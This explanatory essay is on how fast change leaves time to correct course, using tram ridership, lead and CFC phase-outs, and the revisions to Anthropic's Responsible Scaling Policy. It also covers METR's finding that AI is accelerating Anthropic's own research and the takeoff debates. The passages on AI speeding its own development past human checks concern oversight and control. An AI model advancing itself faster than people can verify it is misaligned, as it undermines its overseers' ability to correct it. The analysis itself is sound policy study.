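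The second test needs long, regular records, which are rare. Suppose a city has thirty years of tram passenger figures, and ridership recovers from bad years half as fast in the last fifteen years as in the first fifteen, with the recovery rate falling from 1 to 0.5 a year. The autocorrelation then rises from 0.37 to 0.61. By the usual formula, √((1 − *a*²)/*n*), where *a* is the autocorrelation and *n* the number of figures, an estimate from fifteen yearly figures has a typical error of more than 0.2, so the city could easily miss a rise of 0.24. Monthly figures would hardly help, because if ridership takes about a year to recover, thirty years contain only about thirty recoveries.

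The city could wait for more data, but by then the trams might be gone. Climate scientists have the same problem. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research said that human influence on the climate as a whole is too fast to produce the long records that the 2008 study's method needs. Many technologies spread even faster, and the companies with the best data often change what they count. Some things, such as people's influence over decisions, are also harder to record than ridership.

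New technologies also tend to produce false alarms. Their adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, with slow growth at first, then fast growth, then a levelling off. Jäger and Füllsack tested a dozen simple curves of growth and decline, none of which can tip, and about half of the cases they ran, including S-shaped growth, gave the standard signals. When a number climbs steeply, its values spread out and each lies close to the last, which raises both variance and autocorrelation even though nothing has slowed down. Subtracting the trend first removed all the false signals, and it did the same for the record of global surface temperature. But in a short record it can be hard to tell the trend from the fluctuations.

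For these reasons, the absence of a signal is no evidence that a society is safe, and a signal is at most a reason to look for feedback that could cause a shift. As with the bees, the plain figures may be more useful than the statistics. A council worried about its trams would probably learn more from passenger numbers and the length of the timetable than from the autocorrelation of either.

The direct test that Scheffer and colleagues describe, giving a system a small push and timing its recovery, may suit technology better than climate. An office could switch off one of its programs for a morning every few months and record how long the backlog takes to clear. It would need to keep the interruptions similar and allow for busy seasons. If the backlog took two days to clear in the first year and two weeks in the fifth, the staff would know they had become more dependent on the program, whether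 or not a threshold lay ahead.

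## When slow change leaves time to correct course

An office that can no longer cope without one of its programs still has to agree on a remedy, carry it out and wait for it to work. Retraining the staff may take two years, and the last colleague who could teach them may retire in one. A change leaves time to correct course only if

time to notice + time to agree + time to act + time for the action to work < time to the point of no return

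Slow change leaves more time to correct course, which is why people find it reassuring. But correcting course can also take longer, because people are slower to notice a gradual change, and some they never notice at all.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a harm starts at zero, grows by *v* points a year and becomes irreversible at 60 points. People notice a difference of 10 points or more, but they compare the present only with five years ago, much as the Americans who posted about the weather compared it with recent years. Once they notice, they need ten years to agree, act and see the action work, and the harm keeps growing at the same rate during those years.

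The difference over five years is 5*v*, so people notice only if *v* is at least 2. If the change is too fast, people notice it but can't respond in time. The harm is 10 when they notice and grows by 10*v* while they respond, so it stays below 60 only if *v* is less than 5.

| Speed (points a year) | People notice | Response works | Harm by then | Harm reaches 60 if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
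| 1 | Never | Never | – | Year 60 |
| 3 | Year 3.3 | Year 13.3 | 40 | Year 20 |
| 6 | Year 1.7 | Year 11.7 | 70 | Year 10 |

The slowest change in the table leaves six times as long to act as the fastest, but ends just as badly. If people compared the present with year zero instead, they would notice the slowest change in year 10 and stop it in year 20, when the harm had reached only 20. This fixed baseline removes the lower limit, but the upper limit stays at 5 because people notice fast changes within five years with or without it.

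A slow response can leave no room between the limits. If the response takes 25 years, the upper limit falls to 2, and people with a five-year memory can't correct change at any speed.

Changes that speed up are worse than the table suggests. Suppose the harm grows by 1 point a year for thirty years and then by 4. Had it grown by 4 from the start, people could have corrected it in time, but here the harm is already at 30 when the faster growth begins. People notice 20 months later, and the harm passes 60 about four years before their response works. Someone measuring against a fixed baseline would have stopped the harm ten years before it sped up.

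### Collingridge's dilemma

The illustration holds the response time at ten years, however long the harm has been growing. David Collingridge, who taught technology policy at Aston University, thought the response time would usually lengthen as the harm grew. He described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People could change a new technology cheaply, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

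Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose faults are quick to discover and cheap to fix, since he did not expect much from better forecasting, though it would help. For example, a country unsure how much electricity it will need can build several small power stations, each in a few years, and stop when it has enough. A single huge station that takes a decade to build commits the country before it knows how much electricity it needs.

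Flexibility can be expensive, though. The small stations may produce costlier electricity, and a city that keeps its trams running alongside its new roads has to pay for both. Arthur's model of competing technologies also showed that a buyer may gain most by choosing what everyone else has chosen, which is rarely the flexible option. Collingridge's advice is therefore worth the expense when a mistake would be serious and hard to detect, but not when it would be minor and easy to detect.

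### Harm that is already on its way

Even a perfect measurement of today's harm can come too late if harm appears long after its cause. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, model a decision-maker who keeps raising the level of something, such as greenhouse gas in the air. Each untried level may trigger a catastrophe that strikes only after a random delay, so earlier steps may already have triggered one that has yet to strike. Liski and Salanié call this risk the legacy of the past and show how to calculate it from the history of those steps.

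An invented example shows why the history matters. Two towns each discharge a new chemical into their own lake. In each lake, exactly one of the first 100 tonnes will trigger a disaster, and nobody knows which. After that tonne is discharged, the disaster has a 10 per cent chance of striking in each following year. Both towns have now discharged 50 tonnes and seen nothing wrong, but the first did so at one tonne a year for fifty years, and the second at ten tonnes a year for five.

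At the start, each town had a 50 per cent chance of setting off the disaster with its first 50 tonnes. In the slow town, about 40 of those 50 percentage points were for disasters that would have struck by now. None has, so 10 points remain, against 50 for the possibility that the fatal tonne is still to come. The chance that a disaster is already on its way is therefore 10 in 60, or 17 per cent. In the fast town, only 9 of the 50 points were for disasters that would have struck by now, so 41 remain and the chance is 41 in 91, or 45 per cent.

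Each tonne was no less risky in the slow town, but any harm has had more time to show up there. The absence of visible harm is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a technology that spread in five years than for one that took fifty.

If the fast town stops discharging, its 45 per cent falls to 22 after ten quiet years and to 9 after twenty. It may then be reasonable to start again, which fits Liski and Salanié's result that the best policy can be to stop and resume later. In an earlier version of the paper, *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes* (2019), they found that a rapid past increase calls for more caution afterwards and fewer new steps in total.

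Applying this calculation to a real technology requires knowing roughly how likely a disaster was at the start and how long it would take to appear. Nobody knows this for a new technology, so the model is better for comparing histories than for setting a safe level.

### Agreeing when nobody knows where the threshold is

People who have noticed a danger may still fail to agree on what to do about it. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this with a game played for money in groups of ten. Each player held ten chips worth 10 cents and ten worth €1. Every player lost €15 unless the group gave up at least 150 chips in total. An equal share was 15 chips, which would have cost each player only €6, and most groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which ranged from €10 to €20, made little difference.

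When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed because each player did best to keep their chips, even though this left the group worse off. Getting past 100 required the €1 chips. Within the uncertain range, each additional chip lowered the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point. Leaving aside a small bonus that each chip also paid to the group, that reduction was worth 15 cents to the giver and €1.50 to the group.

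With a threshold between 145 and 155, each chip lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. That makes it worth €1.50 to the giver alone, more than it costs. Once the range is wider than about 15 chips, a chip is no longer worth its cost to the giver. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested whether groups behave differently on either side of this width in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Groups with narrower ranges often avoided the disaster, while groups with wider ranges almost always failed to.

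Uncertainty about the threshold also weakened players' promises. Players who knew the threshold gave roughly what they had proposed and pledged, while those who didn't know it pledged less than they had proposed and then gave even less. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, see the same uncertainty behind the Paris climate agreement's two targets of limiting warming to well below 2 °C and ideally to 1.5 °C.

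Governments have options that the players lacked, such as trade penalties and years of repeated dealing, so the experiments probably make cooperation look harder than it is. But the result still gives reason to doubt that better science alone will bring agreement. Halving the uncertain range from 100 chips to 50 would still leave it three times too wide, and early warning signals seldom locate a threshold that precisely.

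### Ozone and lead

The American engineer Thomas Midgley helped develop two products that the world later spent decades getting rid of. One was a lead additive for petrol that stopped engines from knocking. The other was chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks ultraviolet light.

| Stage | CFCs | Lead in petrol |
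|---|---|---|
| Sales begin | Early 1930s | 1923 |
| Scientists warn of danger to the public | 1974 | 1925 |
| First large restriction | 1978: US ban on most CFC spray cans | 1973: US order to cut lead in stages |
| Agreement among countries | 1987: Montreal Protocol | No worldwide treaty |
| United States stops | 1996 (production) | 1996 (road vehicles) |
| Last countries stop | 2010 | 2021 |
| Result of stopping | Antarctic ozone back to its 1980 level around 2066 | Average lead in Americans' blood down by more than three quarters in about a decade |

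The United States phased out CFCs 22 years after the warning about them, but took 71 years to do the same for lead in petrol. The difficulty of coordinating between countries does not explain the difference. It should have made lead faster to phase out, because a country that removes lead from its petrol keeps most of the benefit, while a country that gives up CFCs alone is still affected by those other countries release. The number of companies does not explain the difference either, since a few firms made most of the world's supply of each.

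Noticing the change seems to have mattered more. British scientists had measured ozone at Halley Bay in Antarctica since the 1950s, so in 1985 they could compare spring ozone levels with earlier ones and report that about 40 per cent had gone. There was no such record for lead. Robert Kehoe, medical adviser to the additive's manufacturer, found lead even in Mexican farm workers who lived far from traffic, and concluded that a certain amount in the body was natural. His laboratory and others paid by the industry did most of the research from then until 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the level Kehoe called natural was about a hundred times too high.

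The danger of lead was already known in the 1920s. Five workers died in 1924 after making the additive at a New Jersey refinery. The following year, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government recognised the danger. But doctors in 1925 could not measure the effect of small doses, so it is a little unfair to count from then. The United States took 31 years from Patterson's paper, not much longer than it took for CFCs.

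Replacements also mattered. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, began supporting limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes. Refiners could also make good petrol without lead, at some cost, but they had little reason to until carmakers began fitting catalytic converters in the mid-1970s. Lead ruins the converters, so its removal from petrol began partly as a side effect of cleaning up other exhaust gases.

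Each case contradicts one half of Collingridge's dilemma. Scientists warned of the danger of leaded gasoline two years after it was first sold, when stopping would have been cheap. The world acted on CFCs after half a century of use, and the substitutes cost less than the industry had warned.

The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund set up in 1990 covered poorer countries' costs. These measures, which Barrett and Dannenberg's players could not use, made joining worthwhile even for a government that cared little about ozone. Governments signed before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. At first they agreed only to halve their use of CFCs by about 1999, and as the evidence grew they agreed to end it.

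Regulators of CFCs had less time to spare than regulators of lead did. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the last stage of the timing condition, waiting for the action to work, takes longer than all the others combined. In a 2009 simulation by Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues, a world without limits on CFCs lost two thirds of its ozone by 2065.

### Forecasts that forget people react

The ozone story is the kind of case the philosopher Stefan Schubert had in mind in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, which argues that people who predict disasters often underestimate how much others will do to avoid them. He calls this "sleepwalk bias". Marx expected the ruling classes to do nothing effective to avert a revolution. Others predicted environmental collapse, exhausted resources, or chaos when computers reached the year 2000. Schubert thinks that in most of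 these cases people acted, and that disaster could have come if they had not.

Suppose a disaster has a 50 per cent chance of happening if nobody reacts, and there is an 80 per cent chance that people will react and prevent it. The real risk is then 10 per cent. A forecaster who announces a 50 per cent risk, without adding that this assumes nobody reacts, has presented a warning as a prediction. This may be useful, because a prediction of disaster alarms people more than a warning does and so makes them more likely to prevent it. But it works only on people who don't correct for it. If they all do nothing because they expect others to react, the risk is 50 per cent.

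Schubert offers the bias as one reason to think forecasts are too gloomy, but one that other reasons may outweigh. This is more careful than the cartoonist Scott Adams's claim that humanity always avoids a slow-moving disaster it can see coming.

His examples are less clear than they look, because some of the predicted disasters would not have happened even if no one had acted. Businesses and governments spent huge sums on repairing their software before 2000, yet some countries that had prepared much less also had few failures. It is hard to tell how many failures the repairs prevented and how much the forecast was exaggerated.

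The history of lead is evidence against Schubert's view. Henderson predicted, in effect, that people would sleepwalk, and for nearly fifty years they did. Schubert suspects that the bias is strongest for slow disasters, presumably because they leave people so long to react. Slow changes do leave that time when somebody is measuring them against a fixed baseline, as the scientists at Halley Bay were. But the pessimist would be right about the change of 1 point a year in the illustration, because the slowness that gives the optimist hope would also keep people from noticing it.

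### Limits fixed in advance

A society that doubts it will react in time can decide in advance what it will do when change reaches a given level, as Quinn advised his self-torturer. It then doesn't need time to agree on a response when that level is reached. If agreeing takes four of the ten years in the illustration, setting a limit in advance raises the fastest change it can correct from 5 points a year to about 8. But people can still rewrite the limit.

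AI companies have tried deciding in advance which AI capabilities would require stricter safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework for doing this, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's policy centred on if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards. According to the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind.

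In February 2026 Anthropic gave up that commitment. It kept the safeguards it already had, turned most of the stricter future ones into recommendations for the whole industry, and promised regular public reports on risk. The reasons that Anthropic (2026) gave match the stages of the timing condition closely:

- *Noticing.* The thresholds proved far more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant that it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but not that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.
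- *Agreeing.* Governments had moved slowly, and politics had turned towards competition and growth.
- *Acting.* One company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report on protecting models from theft by the most capable states called its highest standard "currently not possible".

Anthropic added that its doubt about whether its models had crossed a threshold gave it a weak case for asking others to act, as one would expect from Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. Its main argument was that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace.

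The old limit had been less firm than it sounded. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But many people thought the pause was a binding promise, and Anthropic did not correct them.

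Williams and Freund at first disliked the change, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. By pausing at real cost to itself, Anthropic would also have shown the world that the danger was serious, and a report that admits high risk while justifying the release will not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They came to view it more favourably because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and thought it better for the company to admit this. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin was less forgiving. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Calvin listed the dropped commitment among nine complaints about the company, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of costly steps it had taken for safety.

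Anthropic's defenders also make a general argument against attaching a heavy penalty to a threshold: a company that must stop once it declares a threshold crossed has a reason not to declare it. A fishing fleet that counts its own catch has a similar incentive. The usual answer is to have someone else do the measuring, and Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself.

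Philosophers who discuss the self-torturer say it is reasonable to revise a plan when there is new information. Anthropic's change only partly meets that standard. The company had learned that its tests were inconclusive and that governments were slow, neither of which it could have been sure of in 2023. But it already knew then that it had competitors, and it had written an exception for them.

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research also moved. Such AI could make new models arrive faster than anyone can check them.

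| Version of the policy | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| 2025 | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher; a higher level covers a dramatic speed-up of progress |
| February 2026 | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| July 2026 | Anthropic observes or expects progress at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of AI, and likely to accelerate further |

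Under the 2025 policy, reaching the lower level obliged Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy has no lower level. The July wording also deliberately doesn't count the threshold as crossed if progress stays steady only because AI makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. The company admits it has found this threshold hard to define. But it did keep a fixed baseline, the rate of progress before AI contributed much, so a gradual acceleration would still be measured against that rate even after people got used to the faster pace.

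The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains promises to delay a highly capable model, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, or if all rivals that soon will have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. These promises resemble the conditional pledges that could have saved the Ithaca railway, except that Anthropic judges whether the condition holds. Neither promise applies in a close race between companies with weak safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would support a pause if several leading laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms.

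The test came within months, when Anthropic said in its August risk report that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2 and so had not reached the threshold. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI risks, spent eleven weeks examining the company's data. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. METR's own best guess for October was a factor of 2, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. The philosopher Toby Ord read the published test scores as showing only 1.4. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

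On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR dates the start of the acceleration to about October 2025, some thirteen months before the declaration. At double the earlier speed, that is equivalent to more than two years of progress. UA.News reports in *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* that Anthropic has acknowledged it did not always recognise past accelerations at once and might miss future ones.

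Anthropic then slowed down although no rule forced it to. In September, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. On 30 November he announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. The extra time had already helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. This is some evidence for Williams and Freund's view that the promise to pause was not what mattered most, though nobody can say whether the old policy would have produced a longer delay.

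Anthropic also adopted a waiting period before it uses a new model to help build the next one. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and the company set its own at 14 days.

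## How fast technologies, and AI in particular, transform societies

Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but American factories got most of the benefit about forty years later. A wait of 14 days, or even 90, would hardly have mattered. Whether people will have forty years to adapt to AI depends on how fast developers improve it, others adopt it, and those adopters reorganise their work around it. These speeds can be very different.

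### Electricity in the factory

By the late 1980s many firms had bought computers, yet economists could see little effect on productivity. David (1990) replied that people in 1900 could have said the same of electric generators.

| Year | Electric power in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1882 | Edison opens his New York power station |
| 1899 | 3% of homes have electric light; motors supply under 5% of factory drive |
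| About 1920 | Both shares are near half |
| 1920s | Manufacturing productivity grows much faster than before |
| 1930 | Electricity supplies 80% of factory power |

In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Many owners who bought an electric motor put it where the engine had been. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Builders no longer needed heavy frames to hold the shafts, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and a worker could stop one machine without stopping the rest. But few owners would pull down a working factory for this, so the new layout spread mostly as old buildings wore out.

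In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) attribute the productivity surge after the First World War to this new kind of factory, which needed less capital and produced more per worker. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major branches of manufacturing.

Reorganisation explains only part of the delay. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, links late adoption to problems with power transmission and finance. It also finds that manufacturers who electrified became more productive than those who did not. Average wages rose with electrification, but skilled workers gained more than others and labour's share of income fell.

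Users need much less new equipment to adopt AI. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) compares it to the web, which spread quickly in the 1990s because people already had computers, modems and telephone lines. Most office work had likewise moved onto computers before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Revenue shows how fast adoption has been. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) reports that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

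Even so, AI assisted with only 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025, according to the figure Todd (2026) uses to score forecasts in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Factory motors were at roughly the same level in 1899, as far as such different measures can be compared, but they took seventeen years to get there, while AI took three. Reorganisation may still be slow. A law firm can try a chatbot in an afternoon, but it then has to decide who checks the output, how to train juniors without routine work, and what to charge for a contract that takes ten minutes.

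### How often technology jumps

Technology sometimes advances in sudden leaps. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched the history of technology for such leaps to judge how likely one is in AI. The group measured each leap by how many years the same progress would have taken on the earlier trend. For example, if the longest bridge span grows by 5 metres a year and a new bridge beats the record by 500 metres, the leap counts as 100 years of progress.

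Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found ten events across 37 trends that were clearly leaps equal to more than a century of earlier progress, among them the first atomic bombs and the 1987 discovery of a material that superconducts at unusually high temperatures. Five more were equal to between 10 and 100 years. Because the researchers picked trends they thought might contain leaps, AI Impacts treats this count as a loose upper bound on how common leaps are in similar trends.

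A leap in a technical measure does not necessarily transform society. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was far larger than any earlier ship, but it lost money carrying passengers, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

A society can also be transformed without a sudden leap, which limits what we can conclude about AI from the study. METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time of this length at about 135 days in 2025, down from 185 in 2024. At that rate, ten years of progress would be 27 doublings, or a factor of about 134 million. A model that could suddenly handle tasks six times as long would astonish people, but by AI Impacts' measure it would be less than a year ahead of the trend.

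### The takeoff dispute

"Takeoff" is researchers' term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed in the 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" that takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano, though the leading defender of the gradual view, still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

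A "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with a fast one. At 3 per cent growth a year, roughly the recent rate, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires 19 per cent a year, and if a one-year doubling followed immediately, output would quadruple in five years. A slow takeoff would also change daily life earlier than a fast one, because AI systems well short of superhuman would already be doing much of the world's work.

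Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected AI to bring abrupt change. He argued that a modest change in a mind can have enormous effects, because human brains are a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and broadly similar in design, yet only humans have built rockets. He also argued from feedback. If each improvement that an AI makes to itself leads to 0.9 of a further improvement, the total levels off at ten improvements. If each leads to 1.1, the total keeps growing, even though the step from 0.9 to 1.1 might look small from outside.

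Christiano replied that evolution did not select animals for their ability to build rockets, whereas companies try to make every model useful. Before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, someone will have built a slightly worse one, and companies will already be using it. This is a good reason to expect capabilities to rise fairly smoothly, but a weaker reason to expect the economy to change as smoothly, because the better model may soon replace the slightly worse one.

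Yudkowsky also doubted that people would recognise the moment to act. The 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" cites a psychology experiment from the 1960s in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Three quarters of those sitting alone reported it, but only a tenth did when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets people leave without looking foolish. He expected no equivalent for AI, since some experts would always say that the latest achievement was not the real thing. Even inventors can misjudge how soon their invention will work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that nobody would fly for fifty years, and they flew two years later.

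Each side has been partly right. AI's abilities have mostly risen without the sudden break that Yudkowsky described, but Todd observes that AI has not yet had the large effects on GDP or employment that were supposed to give warning in a slow takeoff. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Christiano as admitting that things had moved "way faster than I anticipated" and putting the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, unless developers slow down. If superintelligence did arrive by late 2027 and soon doubled world output in a year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own test, since the economy could hardly have completed a four-year doubling by then.

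### The pace in late 2026

METR's investigation at Anthropic, published on 5 November, gives the most detailed recent evidence on the pace of AI progress. Its main measurement, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, is that Anthropic's models have improved on a combined index of tests 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and is confident that it was not caused by faster growth in the computing power used for training.

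People outside the company could hardly have seen this. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at released models could still have argued that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one step up, but the unreleased models ruled that out.

Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet progress only doubled. They may be overestimating their gains, as people who rely on AI often do, but a large gain on some work can also produce a modest gain overall. Suppose 45 per cent of the time needed for an advance is work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the rest is waiting for experiments to run. The total time falls to 0.55 + 0.45/12, or 59 per cent of what it was, and progress is 1.7 times as fast. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration, although Anthropic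 removed the detailed analysis of bottlenecks from the published report.

Google DeepMind described a steadier pace in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the laboratory found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The difference between the two laboratories may be real, or the effect may have been too recent to appear in Google's measurements. In an interview published by The News International in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

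The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its forecast more than once as such evidence came in. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. That December the group announced a delay to its forecast, which The Independent covered in *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. It changed the forecast again in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and in two further updates.

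| Date of forecast | What the group expected |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moves his date to "around 2030" |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Little change; Kokotajlo gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

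A "superhuman AI researcher" is roughly an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

METR's report was the main reason for the November change. The forecasters calculated from it that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published less than three months earlier, had given that figure less than a 4 per cent chance even in the most aggressive version of its model. The forecasters then tried several methods of extrapolation and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence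 than it looks, because most of them extend the same few months of data from the same company. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* argues that a superhuman researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not and that some people are overreacting to the report, but that it would be a clear mistake to plan as if superintelligence couldn't arrive that year.

### Steady improvement, sudden replacement

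Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares continuous AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The comparison introduces a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, an average of about 27 percentage points a year.

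Employment can change faster still, because firms choose between workers and AI by comparing costs. In an invented example, clerks handle insurance claims for $15 to $25 each, depending on the insurer. An AI that does the whole job starts at $64 a claim, including the cost of its mistakes, and its cost halves every year. After one year it costs $32, and clerks are still cheaper for every insurer. Its cost later falls from $25 to $15 in about nine months, and in that time AI becomes cheaper than clerks at all of the insurers, although its cost has been falling at the same rate throughout.

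This requires no feedback, so it isn't a critical transition. If AI became expensive again, insurers would want to rehire their clerks. But by then the clerks may have found other work or lost the skill, which would make the change hard to reverse.

The break depends on AI doing the *whole* task. While a person still has to do part of it, AI makes that person more productive, and lower prices may bring in enough new customers to keep everyone busy. If AI does a share *s* of the work on each case, the number of workers needed is proportional to

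demand × (1 − *s*)

| Share done by AI | Growth in demand that keeps employment steady |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | No growth is enough |

Radiology shows the risk of declaring too early that AI has mastered a task. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans. Hinton had also based his picture of the job on a former student who disliked people and only interpreted images, whereas most radiologists do much else. Ten years after the prediction, US regulators have approved many AI systems for reading scans, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

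Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a similar but broader argument in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but they think the speed of its effects will depend on how people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on easily checked work and on open-ended work. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, grants that those who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the growth and the job losses are.

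Their absence fits this argument, but it also fits the example of the insurers, whose payrolls would have shown no effect until AI became cheaper than a clerk. To tell the two explanations apart, economists would have to look at industries where AI already does a whole task for less than people do. If those industries still change slowly, organisations are slowing the change, but if they change within months, the current lack of change elsewhere doesn't predict what will happen later.

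### What the forecasters missed

Close observers noticed that AI was improving quickly, but most did not expect it to continue at that speed. Todd scored about 18 months of forecasts and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on political questions, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected their six-month promises to be met in six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

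Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had been more optimistic than most, but had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at only 7 per cent. He had also predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of problems that take experts hours or days, but it reached 94 per cent in September.

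In the terms used for electricity, the forecasters were most wrong about invention. They slightly underestimated adoption, with most expecting AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025. On reorganisation, Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on GDP or jobs by now, so someone who judged the forecasts by the state of the economy would think they had been good.

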